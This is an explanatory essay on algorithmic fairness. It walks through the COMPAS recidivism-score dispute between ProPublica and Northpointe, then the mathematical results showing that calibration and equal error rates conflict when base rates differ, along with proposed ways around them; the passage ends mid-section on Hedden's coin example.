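# Fairness when algorithms decide about people: competing criteria and what deployment does to them

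## Scoring people, and the dispute over COMPAS

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when it is fair to use an algorithm to score or sort people. Banks score loan applicants, employers score job candidates, and courts score defendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* treats this as a question about fairness in the ordinary sense, not a special moral notion. People disagreed about what is fair long before such software existed. Most of the literature concerns algorithms that help distribute benefits and burdens, such as loans or time in jail, rather than those that translate text or unlock phones.

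COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) shaped the debate more than any other tool. Made by the American company Northpointe (now equivant), it estimates the risk that a defendant will offend again. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica alleged that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe denied this, although the two sides hardly disagreed about the figures.

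### One decision, from arrest to bail

In the spring of 2014, police in Broward County, Florida, arrested 18-year-old Brisha Borden after she and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter and tried to ride them down the street. *Machine Bias*, the ProPublica article that opened the dispute, describes her case from booking to bail, and the case shows the steps of a decision that uses a risk score.

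Northpointe derives its scores from 137 questions, with answers taken from either the defendant or the criminal record. The questions cover whether a parent ever went to jail, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and whether the defendant agrees that "A hungry person has a right to steal." None of the questions is about race.

The designers also need a target variable, the recorded outcome that the algorithm predicts. Northpointe's guide for practitioners defines the target of the COMPAS recidivism score as a new misdemeanor or felony within two years. Nobody records every offense, so people who check the score count new arrests instead, which creates its own problems.

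The software uses the answers to compute a score from 1 to 10, with a formula that the company keeps secret. Borden, who is Black and had a juvenile record of misdemeanors, received an 8. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man whom police had arrested the summer before for shoplifting tools, received a 3, although he had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. These scores are ranks on a ten-step scale, whereas many other tools give a probability. Researchers usually interpret scores as probabilities, so that about 70 percent of the people scored 0.7 should turn out to have the outcome.

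Thresholds then turn the score into a category. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The last step is the action, which in Broward County is a judge setting bail after seeing the score. Judge John Hurley raised Borden's bond from the recommended $0 to $1,000, and she spent two nights in jail. He told ProPublica that he could not recall the case, or whether the score had influenced him. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. Any imperfect predictor will make some mistakes like these, so a pair of cases proves little without knowing how often the mistakes happen and to whom.

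A prediction can be fair even if the decision based on it is unfair, and vice versa. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that officials can use a perfectly fair prediction for nefarious ends, or not use it at all. COMPAS served several purposes. Broward County adopted it to find people it could safely release from crowded jails, and a county official said the risk factors had no bearing on a sentence. In Wisconsin, judges saw the scores at sentencing. One of them, James Babler, sentenced Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools and had a high violence score. After looking at the score, Babler rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and imposed two years in state prison. Tim Brennan, a founder of Northpointe, later testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. Babler then cut the term to 18 months, which he said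 he would probably have imposed without COMPAS.

The choice of threshold is also part of the decision, so two courts could agree on every defendant's risk and still disagree about whom to detain. Let p be the probability that a defendant will reoffend, a the harm of detaining someone who would not have reoffended, and b the harm of releasing someone who does. Detaining has an expected harm of (1 − p)a and releasing has one of pb, so detention does less expected harm when p is greater than a/(a + b). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful detention, it drops to 0.2. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) works through a calculation of this kind on the COMPAS data, with different weights on correct and mistaken decisions. Under one set of weights the best threshold was 0.15, which meant detaining more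 people on the same scores.

### Older ideas of fairness, and what scoring does to them

Courts and employers had standards of fairness before they began scoring people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* traces one of them to the Roman definition of justice as the constant will to give each person his due. Constancy means following a rule, so that cases that are alike in relevant ways are treated the same. This rule is hard to reject, but it does not settle much because it leaves open which similarities are relevant.

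In 1974 the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished between comparative and non-comparative claims of justice. In a comparative claim, what a person is due depends on what others get. In a non-comparative claim, a person's due is "determined independently of that of other people." A defendant who complains that someone with the same record went home the same day is making a comparative claim. A defendant whose file contains another man's conviction has a non-comparative claim, which would stand even if every other file were equally wrong. The two kinds of claim can conflict. Suppose ten candidates deserve an honor and the rules allow only five. Honoring five treats the others worse than their equals, while honoring nobody treats all ten worse than they deserve.

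Two more standards are familiar from law and working life. One forbids basing a decision on a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. The other requires a fair procedure, in which people can give their side and need not reveal humiliating facts about themselves. Procedure seems to matter apart from results, since social psychologists have found that people often care more about how an institution treats them than about the outcome of their case.

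Scoring puts pressure on all of these. A judge can try to treat like cases alike without ever saying how alike they must be. Anyone who tests an algorithm has to say which number should be equal, and between which groups. The question of motive also loses its grip. One can ask whether a judge refused bail because the defendant was Black, but Hedden doubts that it makes sense to speak of an algorithm's motivating reasons, and suggests asking whether group membership causes or explains the result. (The people who build and buy the tool still have motives, of course.)

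A questionnaire that leaves out race can still include items that correlate with it. Brennan told ProPublica that it is difficult to construct a score without such items, which include poverty and joblessness, and that accuracy falls if they are omitted. A permitted variable that stands in for a protected characteristic is called a proxy, though people dispute which variables qualify. A biased formula can also affect far more people than a prejudiced judge, who harms only those who come before that judge. Broward County scored 18,610 people in two years with one formula, at a cost of about $22,000 a year, and Wisconsin's corrections department adopted the same software statewide.

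### Counting the mistakes

The usual statistical measures all come from comparing the predictions with what later happened. The counts below are from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to its article, and cover 7,214 people whom the county scored before trial. A score of 5 or more counts as a flag.

| | Not flagged (1–4) | Flagged (5–10) | Total |
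|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest within two years | 2,681 | 1,282 | 3,963 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,216 | 2,035 | 3,251 |
| Total | 3,897 | 3,317 | 7,214 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome, here a new arrest, occurs. It is 3,251 of 7,214, or 45 percent. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people for whom the outcome did not occur, here 1,282 of 3,963, or 32 percent. The false negative rate is the share not flagged among people for whom it did occur, here 1,216 of 3,251, or 37 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people for whom the outcome occurred, here 2,035 of 3,317, or 61 percent. In symbols, with F for a flag and Y for the outcome, the false positive rate is P(F | not Y), the false negative rate is P(not F | Y) and positive predictive value is P(Y | F), where the upright bar means "given."

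Each of these numbers becomes a standard of fairness only when someone demands that it be equal across groups. Hedden lists eleven proposed standards of this kind. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Equal positive predictive value requires a flag to be right equally often in each group. Statistical parity requires the same share of each group to be flagged, whatever its members go on to do. Many writers reject statistical parity as a test of prediction because even a perfect predictor would violate it if the groups' base rates differed.

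Calibration within groups applies to scores rather than flags. It requires that, in every group, a share x of the people scored x have the outcome. Among people scored 0.3 for repaying a loan, for example, 30 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men must repay. A weaker version requires only that the shares match across groups. This version suits COMPAS, since a rank of 7 does not stand for any particular probability. Hedden states all the criteria in terms of expected frequencies, because a fair algorithm can miss exact equality in a given sample by chance.

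### The dispute of 2016

ProPublica obtained the scores from the Broward County Sheriff's Office through a public records request and matched them by name and date of birth to court records up to April 1, 2016. In a random sample of 400 cases, about 4 percent of the matches were wrong. It counted medium scores as flags along with high ones, on the ground that Northpointe's own guide describes both as drawing more interest from supervision agencies. Split by race, the results were these, with the last five rows worked out from the counts above them:

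| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, not flagged | 1,139 | 990 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 349 | 805 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 461 | 532 |
| New arrest, flagged | 505 | 1,369 |
| Base rate | 39% | 51% |
| Share flagged | 35% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 23% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 63% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Among people who did have a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have gone unflagged. In a regression that controlled for prior record, age, sex and later re-arrest, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to score medium or high. The regression is weaker evidence than the error rates because it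 controls for only a few variables, while COMPAS uses 137 questions, and it cannot show whether the remaining gap comes from answers that help to predict arrest.

Northpointe answered in a paper by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan that the flag was right about equally often for both groups. The last row of the table shows this, and Black defendants do slightly better there, if anything. The company argued that an unbiased rule should be expected to produce unequal error rates when one group has more high scores than the other. According to ProPublica, it also dismissed the error rates as being of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency." This objection has some merit, because a judge setting bail knows the defendant's score but not whether the defendant will be re-arrested. The judge can therefore use the chance of re-arrest given the score, but not the chance of a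 flag given no re-arrest.

*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a second reply, came that September from the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp. They took a smaller set of 5,278 Black and white defendants from the same data and compared re-arrest rates within each risk band. In the low band, 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants had a new arrest. The figures were 53 and 56 percent in the medium band, and 73 and 75 percent in the high band. Once their model included the score, race added no statistically significant information about who would have a new arrest. They concluded that a given score means roughly the same likelihood of re-arrest for either group. This holds less closely for violent offenses, since 38 percent of white and 47 percent of Black defendants in the high band had a new arrest for violence.

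Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica had tested it on people awaiting trial. The complaint is fair, but it applies mostly to Broward County, which was using the scale on people awaiting trial. They also objected that ProPublica had reduced a three-band score to two, so they raised the threshold and flagged only the high band. False positive rates fell to 5 percent for white defendants and 14 percent for Black defendants. Far fewer people were wrongly flagged, but the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate grew.

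Three years later, Barenstein (2019) reported in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that everyone had been using a flawed data file. ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had no new arrest, so it kept 998 people with new arrests whom it should have dropped by the same rule. Without them, the base rates fall to 43 percent for Black defendants and 30 percent for white defendants, and positive predictive value falls to 55 and 49 percent. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's finding that the predictive values are nearly equal also holds, though the gap grows from four points to six. The re-arrest rates in the second reply are probably too high in every band.

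Both sides were right about the numbers, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes. They had divided the same counts by different totals. The 805 Black defendants who were flagged but had no new arrest made up 45 percent of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, and 37 percent of the 2,174 who were flagged. The corresponding 349 white defendants made up 23 percent of white defendants with no new arrest and 41 percent of those flagged. Black defendants therefore fared worse as a share of those with no new arrest, while white defendants fared worse as a share of those flagged.

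The two measures are easy to confuse. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica described the 45 percent as a share of "higher risk" Black defendants, which would be a different and false claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate as a share of the people flagged, which is much closer to Northpointe's measure than to ProPublica's.

The two denominators reflect the different concerns of sentencers and defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. The sentencer wants to know how likely a flagged person is to reoffend. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway, and in Broward County that chance depended heavily on race. The maxim "treat like cases alike" supports Northpointe if being alike means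 having the same score, but ProPublica if it means going on to behave the same way.

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* led with the people whom COMPAS wrongly flagged as high risk. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that critics still say this emphasis gives too little weight to the harm done by people whom a tool wrongly rates as low risk. It also notes a continuing dispute over which base rates to use.

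By December 2016, four research teams had separately concluded that no score could be equal on both measures if the groups being scored had different base rates, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. One team, which included the Cornell University computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, had started by looking for a better score. "We thought, can we fix it?" he said. Broward County kept using the scores as before.

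## Why the main fairness criteria conflict

Those four teams' conclusion follows from arithmetic, which is easier to see in an invented example with round numbers than in the COMPAS data. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. The outcome it predicts, such as a new arrest or a missed loan payment, occurs for 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. The tool gives only two scores, 0.7 and 0.2, and its user flags everyone who scores 0.7.

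| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.7 (flagged), outcome occurs | 420 | 140 |
| Score 0.7 (flagged), outcome does not occur | 180 | 60 |
| Score 0.2 (not flagged), outcome occurs | 80 | 160 |
| Score 0.2 (not flagged), outcome does not occur | 320 | 640 |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Share flagged | 60% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 36% | 8.6% |
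| False negative rate | 16% | 53.3% |

The scores are calibrated within groups, since in both A and B, 70 percent of the people scored 0.7 and 20 percent of those scored 0.2 have the outcome. The user applies one threshold to everyone, and flags are correct equally often in both groups. But among people who do not have the outcome, members of A are about four times as likely as members of B to be flagged. Among people who do have it, members of B are more than three times as likely as members of A to go unflagged. The error rates differ because three times as many members of A as of B score 0.7, not because of prejudice or faulty records.

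### Why equal predictive value makes the error rates differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traced the COMPAS dispute to an equation that holds in any group. Let p be the base rate, and write FPR, FNR and PPV for the false positive rate, the false negative rate and positive predictive value. Of everyone in the group, a share p(1 − FNR) have both the outcome and a flag, and a share (1 − p)FPR have a flag without the outcome. By the definition of positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Therefore

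(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group A this is 1 × 0.429 × 0.84 = 0.36, and for group B it is 0.429 × 0.429 × 0.467 = 0.086, as in the table.

If a tool has equal positive predictive values, the middle fraction is the same for both groups. If its false negative rates are equal too, only the odds of the outcome, p/(1 − p), can differ. The odds are 1 in group A and 3/7 in group B, so A's false positive rate has to be 7/3 times B's. Changing the threshold does not remove the conflict, because the equation holds at every threshold. The one exception is a tool whose flags are never wrong, which is rare in practice. Its false positive rates are both zero, and its false negative rates can then be equal even though it misses people.

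A user can still equalize one of the two error rates. Suppose the user withdraws the flags of 267 of A's 600 flagged members, chosen by lot. Both groups then have a false negative rate of 53.3 percent and a positive predictive value of 70 percent, but the false positive rate is 20 percent in A and 8.6 percent in B. The user also misses 187 more outcomes in A, and 267 people there avoid a flag that anyone in B with the same score would get. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues found a similar limit for probability scores in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showing that calibration is compatible with only one equal-error constraint.

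Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, added another measure, the number of flags divided by the number of outcomes. Group A gets 600 flags for 500 outcomes, a ratio of 1.2, while group B gets 200 flags for 300 outcomes, a ratio of 0.67. That alone might be a reason to call the tool harsher on A, and the COMPAS flags show the same pattern for Black and white defendants. Miconi proved that if base rates differ and the predictor is neither perfect nor trivial, equalizing this ratio, both predictive values, or both error rates across groups makes the other two kinds of measure differ. He pointed out that a user can still equalize some measures of different kinds together. The ratio times positive predictive value equals 1 − FNR, so equalizing the ratio and positive predictive value also equalizes the false negative rate. The groups then differ in their false positive rates and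 in how often people without a flag turn out to have the outcome. The proof also applies to human predictors. Every such predictor fails some measure, but Miconi warned against using this as an excuse, because not every observed bias is a mathematical artifact.

### The theorem about scores

The fairness criteria conflict even without a threshold that turns a fine-grained score into a yes-or-no flag. Chouldechova's equation is about flags, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) showed in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that the conflict also arises in the scores themselves. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration within groups. The second, balance for the positive class, requires that people for whom the outcome occurs have the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the negative class, requires the same of people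 for whom it does not occur. In the example, people with the outcome average 0.62 in A and 0.43 in B, and people without it average 0.38 and 0.24, so both kinds of balance fail.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof is short. Let a group have N people, of whom μ have the outcome. Calibration means that the scores of people with the same score add up to the number of them who have the outcome. Ten people scored 0.7, for instance, have scores adding up to 7, and 7 of them have the outcome. Over the whole group, then, the scores add up to μ. If x is the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it,

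(N − μ)x + μy = μ, which gives x = μ/(N − μ) × (1 − y).

The fraction μ/(N − μ) is the odds again, so group A has x = 1 − y and group B has x = 3/7 × (1 − y). Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, and the two equations can then both hold only if 1 − y is zero. That makes y 1 and x 0, so everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction. If the groups had the same base rate, the two equations would be identical, and balance would not require perfect prediction.

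When base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. A tool that gave everyone the common base rate as a score would meet all three but could not tell people apart, while a more informative score might fail one of them. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so it covers judges who estimate risks in their heads. It also holds whether or not the tool uses group membership.

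Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If a score nearly meets the three conditions, then either its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. "Nearly" is imprecise, because the result does not determine how much unfairness of each kind a given tool must have.

### How large the conflict is

Ten years later, Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answered this with an equation. It requires only that a score be globally calibrated, meaning that of all the people scored x, with the groups pooled, a share x have the outcome. Such a score can still be miscalibrated within groups if people with the same score have the outcome more often in one group than in the other. The other kind of unfairness in the equation is error imbalance, the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same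 outcome. The identity is

weighted miscalibration + weighted error imbalance = mean squared error × difference in prevalence.

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between a person's score and their outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The difference in prevalence is group A's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. Each gap on the left is weighted by the share of the population it concerns times q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of those people who belong to A. A gap therefore counts for more if it affects many people and both groups are well represented among them.

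In the two-group example, the average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for people scored 0.7 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for people scored 0.2. With 800 people at 0.7 and 1,200 at 0.2, the overall average is 0.18. Group A includes 500 of the 800 people with the outcome (0.625) and 500 of the 1,200 without it (0.4167), a difference of 0.2083. The right-hand side is 0.18 × 0.2083 = 0.0375.

On the left, miscalibration is zero. Among people with the outcome, the average scores differ by 0.187. Multiplying this by its weight, 0.4 × 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.0938, gives 0.0175. Among people without the outcome, the average scores differ by 0.137. Multiplying this by its weight, 0.6 × 0.4167 × 0.5833 = 0.1458, gives 0.0200. The two products add up to 0.0375.

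Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget." Its second factor depends only on the population, so a designer can change the total only by changing the tool's accuracy. Suppose better data allow calibrated scores of 0.9 and 0.1, with 500 members of A and 250 of B scoring 0.9. The mean squared error falls to 0.09 and the total to 0.0188, half of what it was. The false positive rate becomes 10 percent in A and 3.6 percent in B, and the false negative rate 10 percent in A and 25 percent in B. Suppose instead that the designer gives everyone a score of 0.4, the base rate of the whole population. Both kinds of balance hold exactly, but the total rises to 0.05, all of it miscalibration, because the actual base rates are 50 percent in A and 30 percent in B.

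An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, while one that reduces accuracy increases total unfairness. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness methods to the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one measure of unfairness tended to increase another and raise the total. This undercuts the common idea of a general trade-off between accuracy and fairness, though accuracy can still conflict with a particular fairness criterion.

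The total is easy to overinterpret because the gaps can be positive or negative and so can cancel. For example, a rule might wrongly flag 28 percent of A and 10 percent of B, and miss 40 percent of A and 12 percent of B. Suppose everyone flagged gets one score and everyone else gets another, and each score is the pooled rate of the outcome among the people who get it. The weighted error imbalance is then exactly zero, even though both error rates are higher for A. Elzayn and Goldin stress that the cancellation is a property of the equation and does not justify the rule. Because gaps can cancel, a smaller total also does not guarantee that every gap has shrunk.

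This link with accuracy holds only for outcomes that either happen or do not. With an outcome on a scale, such as income, the conflict can disappear. Elzayn and Goldin show this with a hypothetical example in which the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The tool's data show only which half each person falls in, so it predicts 0.25 or 0.75. One group makes up 10 percent of the lower half and 90 percent of the upper half, and within each half group membership is unrelated to the outcome. People with the same prediction then have the same average outcome in both groups, and people with the same outcome get the same prediction. Both criteria hold even though the predictions are imperfect and the groups' average outcomes are 0.7 and 0.3. The example is special because the outcome completely determines the prediction. Elzayn and Goldin also give conditions under which the criteria again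 cannot both hold.

### Longer lists of criteria

Someone who accepts that a few criteria conflict might still hope to certify a tool with a well-chosen checklist. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, argue that no finite checklist can do this. They treat a criterion as a comparison of averages, so that statistical parity, for instance, compares the average of a variable that is 1 for people with a flag and 0 for everyone else. Their theorem is that if the two groups' data differ at all, and every criterion on a finite list holds, some other criterion of the same kind fails. Two groups might have the same average income and the same spread of incomes, for example, and still differ in how many of their members are very poor. Geometrically, the difference between the groups is a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion checks one direction. A finite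 list always leaves directions unchecked. (The title refers to the slogan "Gotta catch 'em all.")

Unlike the earlier impossibility results, this one holds even if base rates are equal. But it is weaker than it sounds, because any difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness, so the criterion that fails may be one that nobody has reason to care about. Smola and Smola accept that a finite list can certify a limited family of criteria. The largest possible remaining difference also shrinks as the list grows, provided the list uses the mathematically best criteria. On the COMPAS data, the difference that remained after the best two criteria was too small to measure.

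Checking a score at every possible threshold gets around the theorem, but the older conflicts then return. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, any two of three familiar demands conflict:

| Demands on the score | What can satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity and equalized odds at every threshold | Only a score that carries no information about the outcome |
| Equalized odds at every threshold and calibration within groups | Only a perfect score |
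| Statistical parity at every threshold and calibration within groups | Nothing |

The last row follows from the proof above. A calibrated score averages 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B, so its distribution cannot be the same in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues noted in 2016 that parity conflicts with calibration and with their two balance conditions.

Parity and equalized odds also conflict when p differs between groups. The share of a group that gets a flag is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR. If both error rates are the same across groups but p is not, the shares can match only if 1 − FNR equals FPR. People with the outcome are then no more likely to get a flag than people without it. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate this with a bank that selects mortgage applications for closer review. Of 6,000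 experienced workers, 2,000 repay on time, and of 2,000 young workers, 200 do. In each group, the bank selects 30 percent of the applicants who would repay and 30 percent of those who would not. Both criteria hold, but the selection is no better than a random draw, because 33 percent of the selected experienced workers and 10 percent of the selected young workers repay, the same as in the full pool.

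Bargh and colleagues recommend that regulators compare base rates before imposing statistical parity. Many legal and professional frameworks rely on this criterion, in part because one can check it without knowing the true outcomes. The size of the conflict depends on how far apart the base rates are. If a tool flagged 84 percent of people with the outcome and 36 percent of people without it in both groups of the two-group example, the shares flagged would differ by 0.2 × (0.84 − 0.36), or 9.6 percentage points, far less than the 40 points in the original example.

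### Accepting small differences

Few people who ask for equal error rates mean exactly equal. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) therefore ask whether a model can be fair on several measures at once if each measure may differ between groups by, say, five percentage points. They conclude that this is "much more possible than was previously believed."

Their neatest result covers false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy, the share of all people whom a tool classifies correctly. If the base rates of two groups differ by d and the tolerance is g, the fraction of all combinations of error rates that can meet the three criteria is 4g/d − 4g²/d². For base rates of 50 and 30 percent and a tolerance of five points, this gives 75 percent. However, equal accuracy is an easy requirement to meet. A tool that errs on 20 percent of people with the outcome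 and 20 percent of people without it is 80 percent accurate whatever the base rate, so an imperfect tool can have exactly equal values of all three measures across groups with different base rates.

There is no simple formula when accuracy is replaced with positive predictive value, the measure Northpointe used, so Bell and colleagues counted solutions on a grid by computer. They found 3,640 with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, they still found many solutions when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

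A solution of this kind can have drawbacks. In the two-group example, suppose the user can act on only 250 cases and draws lots among the people who score 0.7, choosing 150 from A and 100 from B. Positive predictive value is 70 percent in both groups. The false positive rates are 9 percent in A and 4.3 percent in B, and the false negative rates are 79 and 76.7 percent, so all three measures agree to within five points. But a member of A without the outcome is about twice as likely to be flagged as a member of B without it. Tolerances in percentage points hide such ratios when the rates are low. The measures agree mainly because the user flags few people, which leaves more than three quarters of those with the outcome unflagged. Flagging so few may be acceptable when a training program has only 250 places, but it is hard to accept in a screening test meant to find a disease.

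Bell and colleagues had a program search five real datasets for lists of people that came close to equality on all three measures, with 30 percent of each list wrong. For employment in New York by race, where base rates ran from 42 to 50 percent, the program found such lists at any length. For travel time by race, where base rates differed by up to 20.6 points, it found lists containing between 5 and 55 percent of the people. For diabetes in a Bangladeshi sample, where base rates were 90 percent for women and 45 percent for men, it found only lists containing 5 to 10 percent. It found no such lists for a German exam in Ukraine, where base rates were 27 percent for rural students and 8.6 percent for urban students.

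The program had the outcomes when it chose the lists, which no lender or judge does. The experiment therefore shows that acceptable lists exist, but not that anyone could find them with the information available at the time of the decision. In the two-group example, suppose group A keeps its error rates of 36 and 16 percent. No error rates for B bring all three measures within five points, but some bring them within ten, such as a false positive rate of 26 percent and a false negative rate of 6 percent. However, if the only information is the scores 0.7 and 0.2, any rule with a false positive rate of 26 percent in B must have a false negative rate of at least 43 percent. Tolerance makes the most difference where base rates are already close or the tool is already accurate, which fits both the approximate theorem and the accounting identity.

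### Calibrated scores with balanced decisions

The impossibility theorems require one output, either a score or a flag, to satisfy both kinds of criteria. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) instead require calibration of the score, and equal error rates only of the flags that result when a user applies one threshold to everybody. The average scores of people with the same outcome may then differ between groups.

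Their method depends on a fact about calibrated scores. A designer can produce a set of flags by applying a given threshold to a calibrated score if, in each group, flagged people have the outcome at a rate of at least the threshold and unflagged people have it at a lower rate. The designer gives each person a score equal to the outcome rate among people with the same group and flag status. The task is then to find flags that meet this condition and have equal error rates across groups.

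The two-group example passes the test at a threshold of 0.4. The most accurate solution is to remove the flags from 203 of the 600 members of A who scored 0.7 and to flag 133 of the 800 members of B who scored 0.2, choosing both groups at random.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 397 | 333 |
| False positive rate | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| False negative rate | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| New score of people with a flag | 0.70 | 0.50 |
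| New score of people without a flag | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Every score is calibrated, one threshold applies to everybody, and the error rates are equal, but the predictions are less accurate. Mistakes rise from 480 to 641, and mean squared error rises from 0.18 to 0.207. The total in the accounting identity also rises, from 0.0375 to 0.0431. Positive predictive value is now 70 percent in A and 50 percent in B, so Northpointe's criterion fails. The score of 0.50 in group B is calibrated only because it combines 200 people the tool had scored at 0.7 with 133 it had scored at 0.2.

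Whether the method works also depends on the threshold. In this example, it has no solution at thresholds between about 0.30 and 0.37. At 0.30 or below, the only solution is to flag everyone, and above 0.50 it is to flag no one.

Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that predictive values will stay unequal and that the decisions will differ from the most accurate ones. They applied the method to the COMPAS data with a threshold of 0.54 and eliminated the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. In a second test, they used survey data on Americans' finances to predict who would pay rent, mortgage and utilities, and required only that more and less educated reliable payers have the same chance of a loan. The most accurate score approved 79.5 percent of the more educated reliable payers and 66.1 percent of the less educated ones. Their method approved 72.7 percent of both and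 raised the lender's loss by about 3 percent, from 0.517 to 0.532 on their scale. Leaving sensitive information out of the data, a common alternative, was worse for both groups and for the lender, with approval rates of 60.3 and 51.8 percent and a loss of 0.591. This result supports their more general point that richer data make the two criteria easier to combine.

### Whether fairness itself is impossible

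All of these proposals assume that the statistical criteria state the problem correctly. Green and Hu reject this assumption in *The Myth in the Methodology*. They criticize machine learning researchers for conceiving of fairness "in terms of statistical metrics" and for treating historical data as an accurate and neutral picture of the world, when the questions at stake are political and ethical. If they are right, proving that two statistics cannot both be equal does not by itself prove that a decision cannot be fair. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, describes the impossibility result as an incompatibility between mathematical definitions of fairness and argues for changing the field's method. Chouldechova had already drawn a similar distinction in her own proof paper, calling fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

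The objection is correct about what the theorems establish. They rule out fairness only if fairness requires both criteria, so someone who thinks it requires only one, or neither, faces no contradiction. But people who find both criteria compelling still face a conflict. In the two-group example, a member of A without the outcome has a 36 percent chance of being flagged, against 8.6 percent for such a member of B. The member of A can object to this without defining fairness as a statistic, and so can someone whose score overstates their risk because the designer adjusted it to balance the errors. A county or bank that uses one tool on both groups will have to leave some complaint of this kind unanswered, unless its predictions become nearly perfect or the base rates converge. The theorems take those base rates as given, but governments can sometimes change them by means other than a scoring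 tool.

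## The view that a score must mean the same for every group

A county or bank that cannot achieve both calibration within groups and equal error rates needs a reason to choose between them. One view holds that fairness requires calibration, and that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. Its reasoning is that people consult a score to find out how likely an outcome is, so a score is fair if it is equally good evidence about everyone who receives it.

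The appeal of calibration is clearest when a score lacks it. Suppose the outcome occurs for 60 percent of people scored 0.7 in group A and 80 percent of those in group B. A judge who takes the score at face value overrates the risk of everyone in A who receives it and underrates the risk of everyone in B. The philosopher Robert Long, quoted in Hu's *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), regards this as equivalent to using the wrong threshold. Pleiss and colleagues warned that a judge who learned of the mismatch would also have a reason to check each defendant's group before interpreting the score. Hedden adds that such scores seem to treat people differently because of their group. Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) connects equal predictive accuracy with the question of what a decision-maker ought to believe.

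The case for a single threshold is that it minimizes expected harm, provided that the harm of a wrongful detention and the harm of a wrongful release don't depend on the defendant's group. A court with a threshold of 0.4 for one group and 0.6 for another would detain a defendant from the first group and release one from the second even if both had a risk of 0.5.

In the two-group example, members of A without the outcome could complain that their false positive rate is higher. Long replies that they can object to a mistake, but that the rate does not show that group membership exposed them to a higher risk of one, because the tool would have flagged anyone in B on the same evidence. Hedden defends only calibration, and does so tentatively. He is open to using different thresholds to correct injustice that arises elsewhere.

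### Coins and rooms

Hedden tests whether fairness requires a criterion by looking for a perfectly fair predictor that violates it. In his example, each person receives a random coin and then goes to one of two rooms, also chosen at random. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that number as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

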